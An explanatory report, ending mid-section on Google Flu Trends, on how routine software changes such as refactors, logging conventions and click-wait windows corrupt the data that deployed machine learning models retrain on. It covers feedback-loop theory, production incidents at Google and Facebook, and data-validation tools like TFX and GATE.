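# How ordinary software changes alter what deployed AI models learn

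## How a deployed model keeps learning, and why its software matters

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a body of data. A deployed model runs inside a product, such as a search engine, a music app, a hospital's record system or a coding tool. Some deployed models stay the same until somebody replaces them, but many others keep learning. The product records what the model did and how people responded, and the company trains the next version on those records, in a cycle called a learning loop.

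Ordinary software produces the records. It determines what counts as a click, how long the product waits for one, and which traffic never reaches the logs. Engineers constantly edit this software for reasons unrelated to the model, such as tidying up a function, moving a button, blocking a kind of spam or adding a feature. Here, a software change means any such edit to code, configuration, interface, prompts or infrastructure that is not intended to change what the model learns. It can still do so, because the data for the model's next version passes through this software.

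### One trip round the loop

Yandex Music, a subscription streaming service, described a complete loop in the *Sona Technical Report* (2026). Its SONA model picks tracks for My Vibe, a personal music stream, on smart speakers. The listener starts the stream without naming an artist, genre or mood, so the choice of track depends on the model and on what the service has logged about that listener.

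When a request comes in, the service collects up to 8,192 events from the listener's history, and SONA proposes and ranks tracks. At the same time, the service logs the request's identifier and the time at which the history ends. The listener then plays some tracks, skips others and occasionally likes one. A stream processor groups these events into sessions, closing each session after an idle gap of a few minutes, but never before 15 minutes have passed.

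Filters then drop suspected fraud and bots, listeners with very short histories, and traffic from test models, whose output would otherwise leak into the training data. Next, the pipeline matches each session to its log entry from serving time and rebuilds the history exactly as SONA had it, using the same code. Without this step, the model would train on inputs it never received while serving, a fault engineers call training-serving skew. The finished examples go into a queue, a training program uses them to adjust the weights, and a new version reaches the speakers every ten minutes. The median time from a listener's skip to a model that has learned from it is 45 minutes.

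A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Yandex grades outcomes in the order like, play, skip, dislike, and trains a larger "teacher" model to reproduce that order. SONA learns to match the teacher's scores. Both models depend on small conventions in the code that records these outcomes. Suppose, hypothetically, that an update to the speaker's software made a pause count as a skip. Listeners who paused a song to answer the door would then look as if they disliked it. The error would reach SONA's inputs within an hour and the teacher at its next daily refresh.

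*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes two complications in a similar loop that ByteDance had built some years earlier. First, a shopper may buy an item days after seeing it, so the system has to store the original request until the purchase arrives. Second, refusals far outnumber purchases, so the pipeline discards most of them before training. That makes the model overestimate the chance of a purchase, and a formula at serving time corrects for it. The pipeline and the formula are in different parts of the code, but both have to use the same rate. If the pipeline keeps one refusal in ten, the model's odds come out ten times too high and the formula divides them by ten. If an engineer lowered the rate to one in twenty to save storage but didn't update the formula, the odds behind every prediction would double.

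### Three ways of updating

SONA and Monolith both retrain on logs. The model gets the recorded situation and predicts the label, and training reduces the error. Companies repeat this on a schedule, at intervals ranging from minutes to months. If a label is wrong, training pushes the model directly toward the wrong prediction.

Supervised fine-tuning is more common for language models. Trainers further train a working model on examples of good output, so the result depends heavily on how they pick those examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta took chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Before each update, the team sampled recent conversations, generated several candidate replies to each, scored the candidates with a separate model, and kept the best one if its score cleared a threshold. They also tested signals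 from users and used two of them to select examples: the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. A change to the app's notifications could plausibly affect the second signal even if the quality of the replies stayed the same.

Other companies also train on usage data. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system in which staff annotate the model's suggestions during live conversations. This cut the time between model updates from months to weeks. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on data from individual users of its coding assistant Copilot unless they opted out. The data GitHub lists includes suggestions that users accepted or modified, their ratings, and how they navigate files.

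*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used simulated users to measure how much the selection step matters. Small language models did tasks by day, and each night Kongsilp fine-tuned them on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. One judge, a model that read users' reactions, mistook polite resignation for satisfaction, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night's training. Across 97 two-week runs on a simulated shopping site, runs with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to end worse (rank correlation −0.81). In a customer-service test, where the customer could not see whether the job was done, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. The models were very small and no real product was involved, but the judge has the same place in this experiment as a filter rule has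 in a production pipeline.

The third way of updating is reinforcement learning, which uses no examples of correct outputs. Instead, software gives each output a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example for the code-completion tool Cursor Tab. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25 and making no suggestion scores 0, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds one in four. Reinforcement learning works best on on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. This favours short cycles of deployment, data collection and training. Cursor releases a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of its coding agent as often as every five hours, according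 to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

The score often comes from a second model that predicts what users would do. Meta researchers trained one to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction, and used it as one reward among several. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports 28% more such reactions in live tests. But a predicted reaction is only a proxy for quality, and training can keep raising the score after quality stops improving. By the reward model's scoring, the twelfth version in Nie and colleagues' series beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but in the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. This reliance on a score makes reinforcement learning vulnerable to software faults in a distinctive way. Because training works only to raise the score, a bug that lets some useless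 output score well will make that output more common.

### Technical debt

Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from a group of Google engineers. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) started from technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts in software cause later. A team that skips tests or leaves old code in place moves faster at first but then spends more time on maintenance. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning adds its own kinds of debt, which are hard to find by reading the code because they lie in the data and in the connections between systems.

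Programmers normally limit the effects of a change by dividing a system into parts with clear boundaries. This doesn't work inside a trained model, because training sets the weights on all the inputs together. If the values of one input change, the weights on all the others may shift the next time the model is trained. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to sampling methods, learning settings and data selection.

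Other systems can also use a model's output without its owners knowing. For example, one team logs its model's predictions, and another team builds a system that uses the log without telling the first team. The second system is called an undeclared consumer. The second team's model may then start behaving differently because of a change the first team made and the second team never heard about.

A model can also have unstable data dependencies, which are inputs that another team can change at any time. Sculley and colleagues point out that even correcting an input can do harm. If an input has been miscalibrated for a year, the model has adapted to the miscalibration, and an unannounced correction makes the model wrong.

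Two of their examples show how mundane the triggering change can be. In one, a shop moves from old product numbers to new ones and, to ease the transition, keeps both as inputs to the model. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old number for some old products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which looks unused because the shop's database no longer needs it. The other example is one line from a list of things a training job's configuration has to account for: "Feature A was incorrectly logged from 9/14 to 9/17." The logging works again after three days, but the faulty records stay in the archive, so every later training job that covers those dates needs either a rule to exclude them or an automatic check on incoming data that catches them.

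In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it later trains on, as when a recommender learns only from responses to the tracks it chose to play. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems with no connection in code change each other's data through users' behaviour. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page on which one system picks products and another picks reviews. If the product choices improve, people click differently on the reviews, and the review system learns from those clicks. They add that loops are harder to detect when they work slowly, which can happen when a model updates infrequently.

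These arguments rest on experience. The paper reports no measurements, so readers cannot learn from it how often deleting a line of code damages a model or how large the damage tends to be. The product numbers are hypothetical, and Feature A does not belong to any named system. However, the paper describes mechanisms specific enough to look for in real incidents.

### The loop in symbols

Write w(t) for the weights of version t, s(t) for the state of the software around it, and D for the data that the two produce together:

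D(t) = D(w(t), s(t))

w(t+1) = the weights that best fit D(t)

An engineer who changes the software s normally tests the product with the current weights. The pages load, the buttons work, and the model returns the same answers as before. The change doesn't affect the model until the weights update to w(t+1), after the test has passed.

The simplest case has a single weight and a straight-line response:

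w(t+1) = b + k·w(t)

Let w be a recommender's estimate of how much people like a genre of music. The higher the estimate, the more the recommender plays the genre, and the more plays of it appear in the logs. Each update replaces w with b + kw, where b is what the data would show without the model's influence and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is between −1 and 1, the estimate settles at w = b/(1−k), where another update no longer changes it. With b = 2 and k = 0.8, it settles at 10.

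Now a software change adds d = 1 to b. Perhaps the app begins to log short plays that it used to ignore. The next version moves from 10 to 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, the one after that to 11.8, then to 12.44, and the sequence comes to rest at 15. In general the resting point moves by d/(1−k), so that with k = 0.8 a shift of 1 becomes a shift of 5. How far the estimate has moved after a given number of updates depends heavily on k:

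| Updates since the change | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.36 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.46 | 10 |
| Final | 2 | 5 | no limit |

After one update, the three loops look identical. At k = 0.8, a team that checks only the first new version would see a fifth of the eventual effect, and could not tell from that one number which of the three loops it was in.

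A software change can also alter k. If the software started a genre automatically instead of waiting for listeners to choose it, the data would depend more on the model's own choices. If k rises from 0.8 to 0.9, with b still at 2, the resting point doubles from 10 to 20. Negative feedback instead damps a disturbance, but with some oscillation.

Unlike the error from a permanent fault, the error from a temporary one fades, provided each version learns from fresh data alone. If the extra 1 enters the data for a single round, the error shrinks by the factor k at each later update, so at k = 0.8 about a tenth of it remains after ten more rounds. A pipeline that retrains on the whole archive includes Feature A's three bad days in every run.

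### When repeated retraining settles down

Real models have more than one weight. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory for the general case, in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes they predict. In one of their examples, a bank rates an applicant as risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ, and they ask what happens if the bank retrains repeatedly, each time fitting the data that the last model brought about. A model that retraining leaves unchanged is called performatively stable, which is the general form of the resting point above.

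Their main theorem is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, from any start, if

ε < γ/β

The constant ε measures how sensitive the world is to the model. It bounds how far the distribution of data moves for each unit of change in the weights. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The other two constants describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. β bounds how sharply the loss's gradient, the correction that a data point makes to the weights, can change when the data point or the weights change slightly. γ is the least curvature of the loss. The smaller γ is, the flatter the loss can be around its minimum, and the further a slight change in the data can move the best weights.

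Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio corresponds to k. In the one-weight loop with a squared-error loss of ½(w − y)², β and γ both equal 1 and ε equals |k|, so the theorem's condition becomes −1 < k < 1. If a software change moves the data by at most δ for any given weights, the same inequality shows that the stable point moves by at most (β/γ)·δ/(1 − εβ/γ), which generalizes the amplification formula d/(1−k).

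Settling down is not the same as settling somewhere good. Perdomo and colleagues work through a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, a case that reduces exactly to the one-weight loop with b = μ and k = ε. Retraining ends at μ/(1−ε), whereas the forecast with the lowest error, once its own influence counts, is μ/(1−2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, those are 0.27 and 0.40. (In this example ε has to stay below one half, so the loop can never quite double a disturbance.)

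The theorem also assumes that the map D(·) stays fixed, so that the same model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. A software change breaks this assumption. The loop then moves towards a new stable point, and if changes are frequent it may never reach one. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, handle part of this problem by treating the data as a mixture, with a share 1−α that responds to the model and a share α that drifts for outside reasons. The condition loosens to ε < γ/((1−α)β), where α is the smallest outside share in any round, and the accumulated extra error grows with the total distance the stable point moves. Data that the model cannot influence weakens the loop. If a quarter of the data in the genre example were of this kind, k would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and the amplification from 5 to 2.5. Their formula still keeps the responsive part, D(θ),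 fixed, but a new button that changes how people react to the model would alter it.

Neural networks, which include nearly all the models in use today, do not satisfy the strong convexity assumption that γ measures. Strong convexity in the weights means that the loss is shaped like a single bowl with sides that curve everywhere. A neural network's loss has no such shape, if only because many different settings of the weights produce the same predictions. A better proof could not simply drop the assumption, because Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, for which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. Taking small training steps instead of refitting the model completely does not help either, because *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) establishes γ/β as a sharp threshold for gradient descent as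 well.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) puts the conditions on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the predictions even when the network is not convex in its weights. With this approach, retraining converges to a stable classifier or to a small neighbourhood of one. However, the approach needs a stricter measure of how the data respond to the model, which is finite only if every model gives rise to the same range of possible data. That condition seems hard to meet for a recommender or a chatbot, because a new version can draw out behaviour that no user showed before.

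Sudden jumps in the data are a problem for both versions, and software often causes them. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 when the weight is at least one half and 1 when it is below. Retraining then switches the weight back and forth between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. A rule that hides every item scoring below a cut-off can make the data jump in much the same way.

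A neural network in a learning loop that doesn't meet these conditions loses the guarantee, but it won't necessarily diverge. SONA, for example, is a neural network with one of the fastest loops on record, and it raised the number of active users by 4.53% in Yandex's live test. Operators can't determine the strength of the feedback from the theory, so they have to measure it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding small random disturbances to a live model's predictions and checking whether they appear in later inputs. When the feedback is linear, an ordinary regression of the later inputs on the added noise is enough to estimate it.

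## Google and Facebook: faulty logs that became training data

### A feature stuck at −1

A code cleanup at Google once damaged a model that retrained every day. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the case in a short example drawn from a real outage. The servers logged every request the model handled, a later step added the outcome as a label, and the labeled requests became the next day's training data.

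An engineer refactored part of the serving code, reorganising it without intending to change what it did. The new code had a bug that set one of the model's features (inputs) to −1 for part of the traffic, whatever the true value was. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest this could happen if the server requests the value from another system, the request fails, and the code passes on the error value.

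Because −1 is a valid whole number, nothing crashed and the model kept making predictions, though worse ones on that slice. The servers logged the −1s, and the next training job treated them as real data about users, so the new model learned from the error. It went into service while the bug was still there, so the next day's logs contained the error too, and the cycle repeated until somebody found the bug.

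The paper describes each step from the refactoring to the retrained model, which was learning in production. It doesn't name the product or the feature, or give figures for the slice or the lost accuracy, so the numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose the feature is the age of an account in days, and the code has always used −1 for accounts opened that day. These accounts make up 2% of traffic and click on 1% of what they see. The bug now gives −1 to another 10% of traffic, from older accounts that click on 3%. The click rate among all examples marked −1 becomes (2 × 1 + 10 × 3)/12, or about 2.7%. Unless another feature distinguishes the new accounts, the retrained model will predict 2.7% for them, almost three times their true rate, even though their own data is correct. The model also can no longer use account age for the older accounts affected by the bug.

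This kind of damage barely changes the figures most teams watch. If a model is right 90% of the time on all traffic, and a bug lowers its accuracy by 10 points on 10% of that traffic, overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89%. A weekend or a holiday could easily cause a one-point dip. If the bug affected only 2% of traffic, accuracy there would have to fall by 50 points to lower the average as much.

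Testing the new model before release may not catch the problem either. Pipelines commonly score each new version on examples held back from the latest logs, which contain the same −1s. Suppose the old model treats −1 as a sign of a brand-new account and gets 80% of the slice right. The retrained model has learned to mostly ignore −1 and gets 84%. Overall accuracy rises from 89% to 89.4%, so the new version passes as an improvement.

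Google had other outages that began with a mismatch between software and model. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on the experience of Google's engineers, describes cases in which the format of the data reaching a model changed and nobody updated the model. The suggestions got worse and users clicked on fewer of them. The guide doesn't cover retraining in these cases, but if a model were retrained on users' clicks, the missing clicks would look like a lack of interest in the suggested items.

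### Late clicks at Facebook

In the Google outage, the inputs were wrong. Labels can also be wrong, and in online advertising they depend on a timer. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, by Xinran He, Junfeng Pan and colleagues (2014), describes how Facebook produced its labels. The software records a click when it happens, but users send no signal when they decide not to click, so the software has to decide how long to wait before labeling an ad as not clicked.

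When Facebook shows somebody an ad, it stores the impression in a buffer with an identifier for the request. A program called the online joiner labels the impression as a click if a click with the same identifier arrives before the waiting window closes, and as "no click" otherwise. The labeled example then goes to the trainer, which updates the model almost continuously.

A long window for counting clicks takes more memory and delays the training data, while a short one misses more clicks. Twitter's ads team found that most clicks came within five minutes of an ad's appearance but some came hours later (Huyen, *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, 2022). Any window therefore makes the measured click rate a little too low. Xinran He and colleagues found that a window of manageable size could reduce this bias to fractions of a percent, and that they could measure and correct the rest.

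That correction works as long as clicks keep arriving at the usual speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ads have a true click rate of 2%. A new version of the app sends clicks in batches to save battery, so 30% of them now reach the server after the window has closed. Of every 1,000 impressions, 20 still lead to a click, but only 14 of those clicks reach the joiner in time, so the model learns a click rate of 1.4%.

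Phones don't all update on the same day. If a share s of users has the new version and the model can't tell the versions apart, the learned rate is 2% × (1 − 0.3s). That gives 1.94% when a tenth of users have updated, 1.7% when half have, and 1.4% when all have. On a chart, the decline would look as if people were slowly losing interest in ads.

The lower estimate also reduces the number of ads shown, because the system values an impression partly by the predicted chance of a click. A bid of $1 per click is worth 2 cents per impression at the true click rate, but only 1.4 cents at the model's estimate. If the minimum price for a space on the page is 1.5 cents, the ad doesn't appear. If the estimates for all pay-per-click ads fall by the same proportion, their order relative to each other stays the same, but they can still fall below a minimum price or lose the space to ads priced per view.

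The estimate stays at 1.4% each time the model retrains, because users still click on 2% of the ads and the joiner still misses 30% of those clicks. It would fall to 0.98%, then 0.69% and so on only if each round's clicks depended on the previous round's prediction, but a person's decision to click on an ad doesn't depend on the model's prediction. This is the case k = 0 in the one-weight loop described earlier.

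If a low estimate stops an ad from appearing, the ad collects no new clicks, so its estimate may stay too low for a while after an engineer fixes the app. Dividing the measured click rate by the share of clicks that arrive in time would give the right answer, 1.4%/0.7 = 2%. But a team using an outdated share of 99% would divide by 0.99 and get 1.41%.

Xinran He and colleagues consider a more drastic fault, in which the stream of clicks stalls while impressions keep coming. The joiner then labels nearly everything "no click", the model starts to predict click rates close to zero, and the system may show fewer ads. They give this as an example of why a learning system needs protection, and do not report that it happened. They suggest disconnecting the trainer automatically if the data change suddenly. A stalled stream would trigger this safeguard quickly, but an app update that spreads over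 several weeks might not.

### Testing data like code

Zinkevich and colleagues' remedy was a system that tests incoming data much as programmers test code. It is part of TFX, Google's machine learning platform, and hundreds of product teams were using it to check several petabytes of data a day.

The system works from a schema, a file that describes what the data should look like. For each feature, it gives the type (such as whole number or text), the minimum share of examples that must contain the feature, how many values one example may hold, and which values are allowed. It can also mark a feature as experimental or in production, since missing values matter less in an experimental feature. The system drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers then correct it and keep it under version control, like code.

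The simplest checks compare a single batch of data with the schema. An unexpected value may mean the data are wrong, or the schema is out of date because, say, the product has launched in a new country. The system proposes a change to the schema, and an engineer either accepts it or looks for a bug. These checks would catch the stuck feature at Google only if the schema ruled out −1. If −1 is an allowed value, as in the account-age example, every faulty row looks normal on its own.

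Comparing batches reveals the fault, because −1 is much more common than it was the day before. The system compares data from successive days, and it also compares training data with serving data. It can look up the same request in both datasets and check that each feature has the same value.

The hard part is deciding how much difference is too much. A standard tool is the chi-squared test, which measures whether a difference between two batches is larger than chance would produce. For a yes-or-no feature with n examples in each batch, the test statistic is roughly

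nΔ²/(2p(1−p))

where p is the share of "yes" and Δ is the change in that share. Suppose the share moves from 50% to 50.1%. With 100,000 examples a day the statistic is 0.2, far below the usual alarm level of 3.84. With ten million examples it is 20, and the alarm goes off. The change is equally trivial in both cases, but no two days of real traffic are exactly alike, and at Google's volumes the test picks up practically any difference.

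Zinkevich and colleagues therefore measured the size of the change instead. If p(i) is the share of examples with value i in one batch and q(i) the share in the other, their distance is

d = max |p(i) − q(i)|

or the largest change in the share of any single value. An engineer can set a threshold for this without knowing much statistics. A threshold of 0.05 means that no value may gain or lose more than five percentage points overnight.

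In the account-age example, the share of −1 rises from 2% to 12%, so the distance is 0.10 and the alert fires. If the bug affected only 1% of traffic, the distance would be about 0.01 and the alert would not fire, even though the feature had become useless on that slice. Detecting the bug would require comparing that slice separately. O'Reilly's guide recommends splitting the data this way, for example by region, and alerting when the proportions change. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) goes further and counts a changed distribution "on some slice" as a breach of a model's reliability targets, alongside stuck training and slow serving.

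The system also tests the training code by generating artificial data that fit the schema and running the code on them. This can reveal, for example, that the code takes the logarithm of a number the schema allows to be negative.

Several teams improved their products with these checks. The team behind Google Play's app recommendations found that a few features were always present in training but always missing from the serving logs. In a live experiment, removing this mismatch raised app installs from the store's main page by 2%. Another team used a model to decide how to collect customer feedback inside apps. Separate pieces of code prepared its training and serving data, and one text feature was in mixed case in training but lower case in serving. The model therefore treated the same word in a different case as a different value. The team converted the training data to lower case, and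 the model measurably improved.

A third team builds lists of people who resemble an advertiser's existing audience. While the team was moving from one machine learning platform to another, the checks found that much of the training data lacked some features because of a bug in the code that generated it. The system's builders chose these cases, so the cases are better evidence of what it can catch than of how often it misses something.

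### Too many alerts

Checking every feature on every slice of the data produces many false alarms. If a pipeline tests 20,000 features daily and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will produce an average of 1,000 false alarms a day. Repeating the tests for each of 50 countries would produce 50,000. Engineers soon stop reading the alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue.

This had happened at the large technology company studied in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). Shankar did the work as an intern at Meta, which also employed two of her co-authors. The company already checked data against schemas but still had many corrupted features. Engineers had to set an earlier tool's alert thresholds by hand, and they eventually abandoned the tool. False alarms can also block retraining, which leaves the model in production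 to go stale.

Their method, GATE, first computes six statistics for every feature in each day's data, including the mean, the share of examples that have a value, the number of distinct values and the distance from the previous day's distribution. It then expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its average over the past week.

Next, GATE groups features that tend to move together. A video app may have one feature for watching at least one second, another for two seconds and another for five, and a single bug will disturb them all. GATE averages the scores within each group so that these related changes count as one disturbance. Finally, it compares the day's profile with the most similar earlier days and raises an alert if even those differ greatly from it. Because each day has its own summary, the method can compare a Sunday with other Sundays instead of with an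 average of the week.

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two recommender pipelines, with about a month of data from each and at least 20,000 features. They set every method to catch 90% of the bad days and measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct. Their best method, usually GATE, had 2.9 times the precision of an earlier anomaly detector on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, or 2.1 times on average. Its average precision, a measure that covers all alert thresholds, was 2.3 times the earlier detector's on the first dataset and slightly lower on the second. Scoring a day took about five seconds, or 50 with the grouping step.

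The test was small. On the first dataset, about five days in the month (17%) met the strictest definition of failure, so one more or one fewer false alarm could noticeably change the precision. The definition also covers any day on which the model's error or calibration got much worse, or clicks fell sharply, whatever the reason, so a correct alert did not always mean that the logs were faulty.

GATE may also have difficulty with slow changes. It needs about a week of data before its alerts become meaningful, and it is deliberately tolerant of gradual drift because some features, such as users' ages, naturally rise over time. The delayed clicks in the Facebook illustration would also increase gradually as more phones received the update.

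Still, the method helped with at least one real fault. Engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a sharp drop in a model's performance. Most of the model's more than 10,000 features had at least one odd statistic. The group that GATE ranked as most anomalous included many audio features, which led the engineers to a bug involving sound. Shankar and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which a new release of a social media app breaks the audio, and any model retrained on that day's data learns from the corrupted features. They don't report whether the real bug came from an app release, or whether a model had already retrained on the faulty data.

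False alarms are still a problem. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with several methods, including the population stability index, which adds up (p(i) − q(i)) × ln(p(i)/q(i)) over all values i. The index raised frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 examples and became steadier with larger ones. A team that splits its traffic finely enough to find a local bug may therefore have too few examples in each slice to tell a bug from noise. This is the opposite of the problem with the chi-squared test on Google's huge batches.

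Automatically written checks don't remove the trade-off. *PrismaDV* (2026) points out that tools which derive rules from sample data, including the one in TFX, often produce rules that are too strict, which causes false alarms, or too general, which lets errors through. It proposes generating tests that cover what the downstream program relies on in the data. For a model that learns from clicks, such a test might check how long clicks take to arrive, which a general rule about allowed values would not cover.

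Other recent work looks for faults that leave each individual table valid. Apps log clicks, scrolls and plays, and other programs then add these up by session, then by profile, account and region. *Hierarchical Robust PCA for Scalable Data Quality Monitoring in Multi-level Aggregation Pipelines* (2025) observes that a subtle logging inconsistency can pass checks on schemas and row counts at every level. Its method learns the usual pattern across the levels and separates isolated corruptions from it.

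### From an alert to a cause

Netflix found faulty labels by tracking engagement for individual titles. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much engagement each title adds compared with what would happen without it. When one title's score suddenly dipped while similar titles stayed fairly stable, the developers investigated and found that the recommender's data misattributed some of that title's positive labels. A single title accounts for a tiny share of Netflix's traffic, but the comparison with similar titles made the dip stand out by ruling out a general fall in viewing. The paper doesn't trace the misattribution to a particular software change.

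Companies can also check the recommendations directly. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor that samples product recommendations every four hours and uses a language model to judge whether they make sense, such as whether the items in a bundle belong together. The monitor had run in production for more than six months. High alert rates for one bundle placement revealed a defect in how the system blended in backfill items, and led the company to improve its bundling algorithms. This kind of monitor can detect bad output even when every column of the data looks normal, but people still have to work out which software caused it.

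Isolating the root cause is often the slowest step. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' reports, found that this was the challenge its sources mentioned most often. Existing tools mostly check one component at a time. The review recommends giving each request an identifier that stays with it through every stage. It also recommends tests in which researchers deliberately corrupt some data and check whether the monitoring finds the component at fault.

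Many teams already measure data quality at several points. The teams in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study based on seven sessions with practitioners, tracked it in raw data, processed feature tables and the model's final inputs. If the raw data are sound but the feature table is not, the fault is in the code that produces the table. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) also describes notifying the monitoring system whenever somebody changes the code that computes a feature. With such a notice, an engineer at Google could have connected the sudden −1s to the refactoring.

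Sometimes a model's results get worse even though nothing is broken. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes an online yarn shop where customers complain about odd search results while revenue falls. An engineer checks the model's configuration, training and serving, and finds nothing wrong. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 recent queries with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. The weather has turned warm and people want lighter yarn, but the shop's best supplier has almost none left. The model is recommending other things because it can't recommend what is out of stock. The story is an anonymised and recast version of a real outage, so it is useful as an exercise in diagnosis but not as evidence about a particular company.

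The opposite mistake may be more common. Huyen argues that a large percentage of apparent shifts in the outside world are internal errors, such as a bug in the data pipeline, the wrong model version, or an interface fault that forces people to behave differently. The technical chief of a monitoring company told her he estimated that human error caused 80% of the drifts his service detected. This is one executive's guess about his own customers, but it gives some reason to check recent software changes before concluding that users have changed.

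### How many outages come from machine learning itself

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) went through Google's records of outages in one of its largest and oldest continuously running machine learning pipelines. Most of the outages had causes that were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the difficulty of running a program across many computers.

Published summaries of the study differ on the share of failures attributed to machine learning, though both put it well under half. Huyen reports that 60 of the 96 failures had no direct connection with machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, attributes 30% to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Her figures leave 30% in neither group, so the definition of a machine learning failure may differ between the two summaries.

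An ordinary software failure, with a cause outside machine learning, can still change what a model learns. Huyen gives the example of a pipeline that joins data from several sources incorrectly. If the pipeline attached clicks to the wrong impressions, the model would train on the wrong labels. The refactoring that produced the −1s was also an ordinary software failure.

The count also includes only the outages that people noticed. People soon notice a crashed server or a stalled pipeline, but the model with the stuck feature kept answering requests and lost accuracy on only part of its traffic. Such errors are easier to miss, so they probably make up a larger share of all faults than of recorded outages.

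## Google Flu Trends: search improvements that changed the data

Google Flu Trends was a public service that estimated flu levels from web searches. Its estimates were too high almost every week from August 2011, but the press paid little attention to the error until early 2013. Unlike the Google model with the stuck feature, which retrained every day, this model was fitted in 2008 and again in September 2009. Google then left it alone for four years while the search engine that supplied its data kept changing. Because the model wasn't learning during those years, a software change could harm it only through its inputs.

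### How Google built the model

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figures come out after a delay of one to two weeks. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues aimed to estimate these figures with a delay of about a day.

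They took 50 million of the most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches in nine regions. They tested how well each search on its own tracked the CDC figures, and ranked the searches by the result. Then they added up the top searches and checked the total against weeks they had held back. The fit was best with 45 searches and dropped steeply after the 81st, "oscar nominations". The final model was one equation:

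logit(I) = b + a·logit(Q)

Here I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of the 45 searches, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1−p)). Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the model to 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in each of nine regions. Over 42 later weeks, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

For small shares, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm. If a is close to 1, a 50% rise in Q therefore raises the estimate by about 50%, whatever caused the rise. Suppose 2% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, and a new link on the results page makes the 45 searches 50% more common. The estimate rises to about 3%, although no more people are ill.

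The model also counted exact wordings, so it treated "flu indications" and "indications of flu" as different searches. Suggested searches could therefore distort the estimate even if people didn't search more often. People who would have typed a dozen different phrases might all click the same suggestion, and Q would rise if that phrase was on Google's list.

### Four years without a refit

The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the spring wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that it had registered about 3% of the extra illness in the CDC's national data. Google launched a new version on 24 September 2009, fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 search terms instead of about 40, according to Cook, Conrad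 and colleagues (2011) in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*.

Cook and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, said that the company updated its models annually, and a 2014 company post, Stefansen's *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, also describes yearly retraining. But in 2013 another Google team, Copeland, Romano and colleagues, wrote in *Google Disease Trends* that the models had been updated only once since the launch, because the 2009 model had performed well in the following years. Copeland and colleagues' account is more likely to be right for the United States, since Olson and colleagues also list only two versions up to March 2013.

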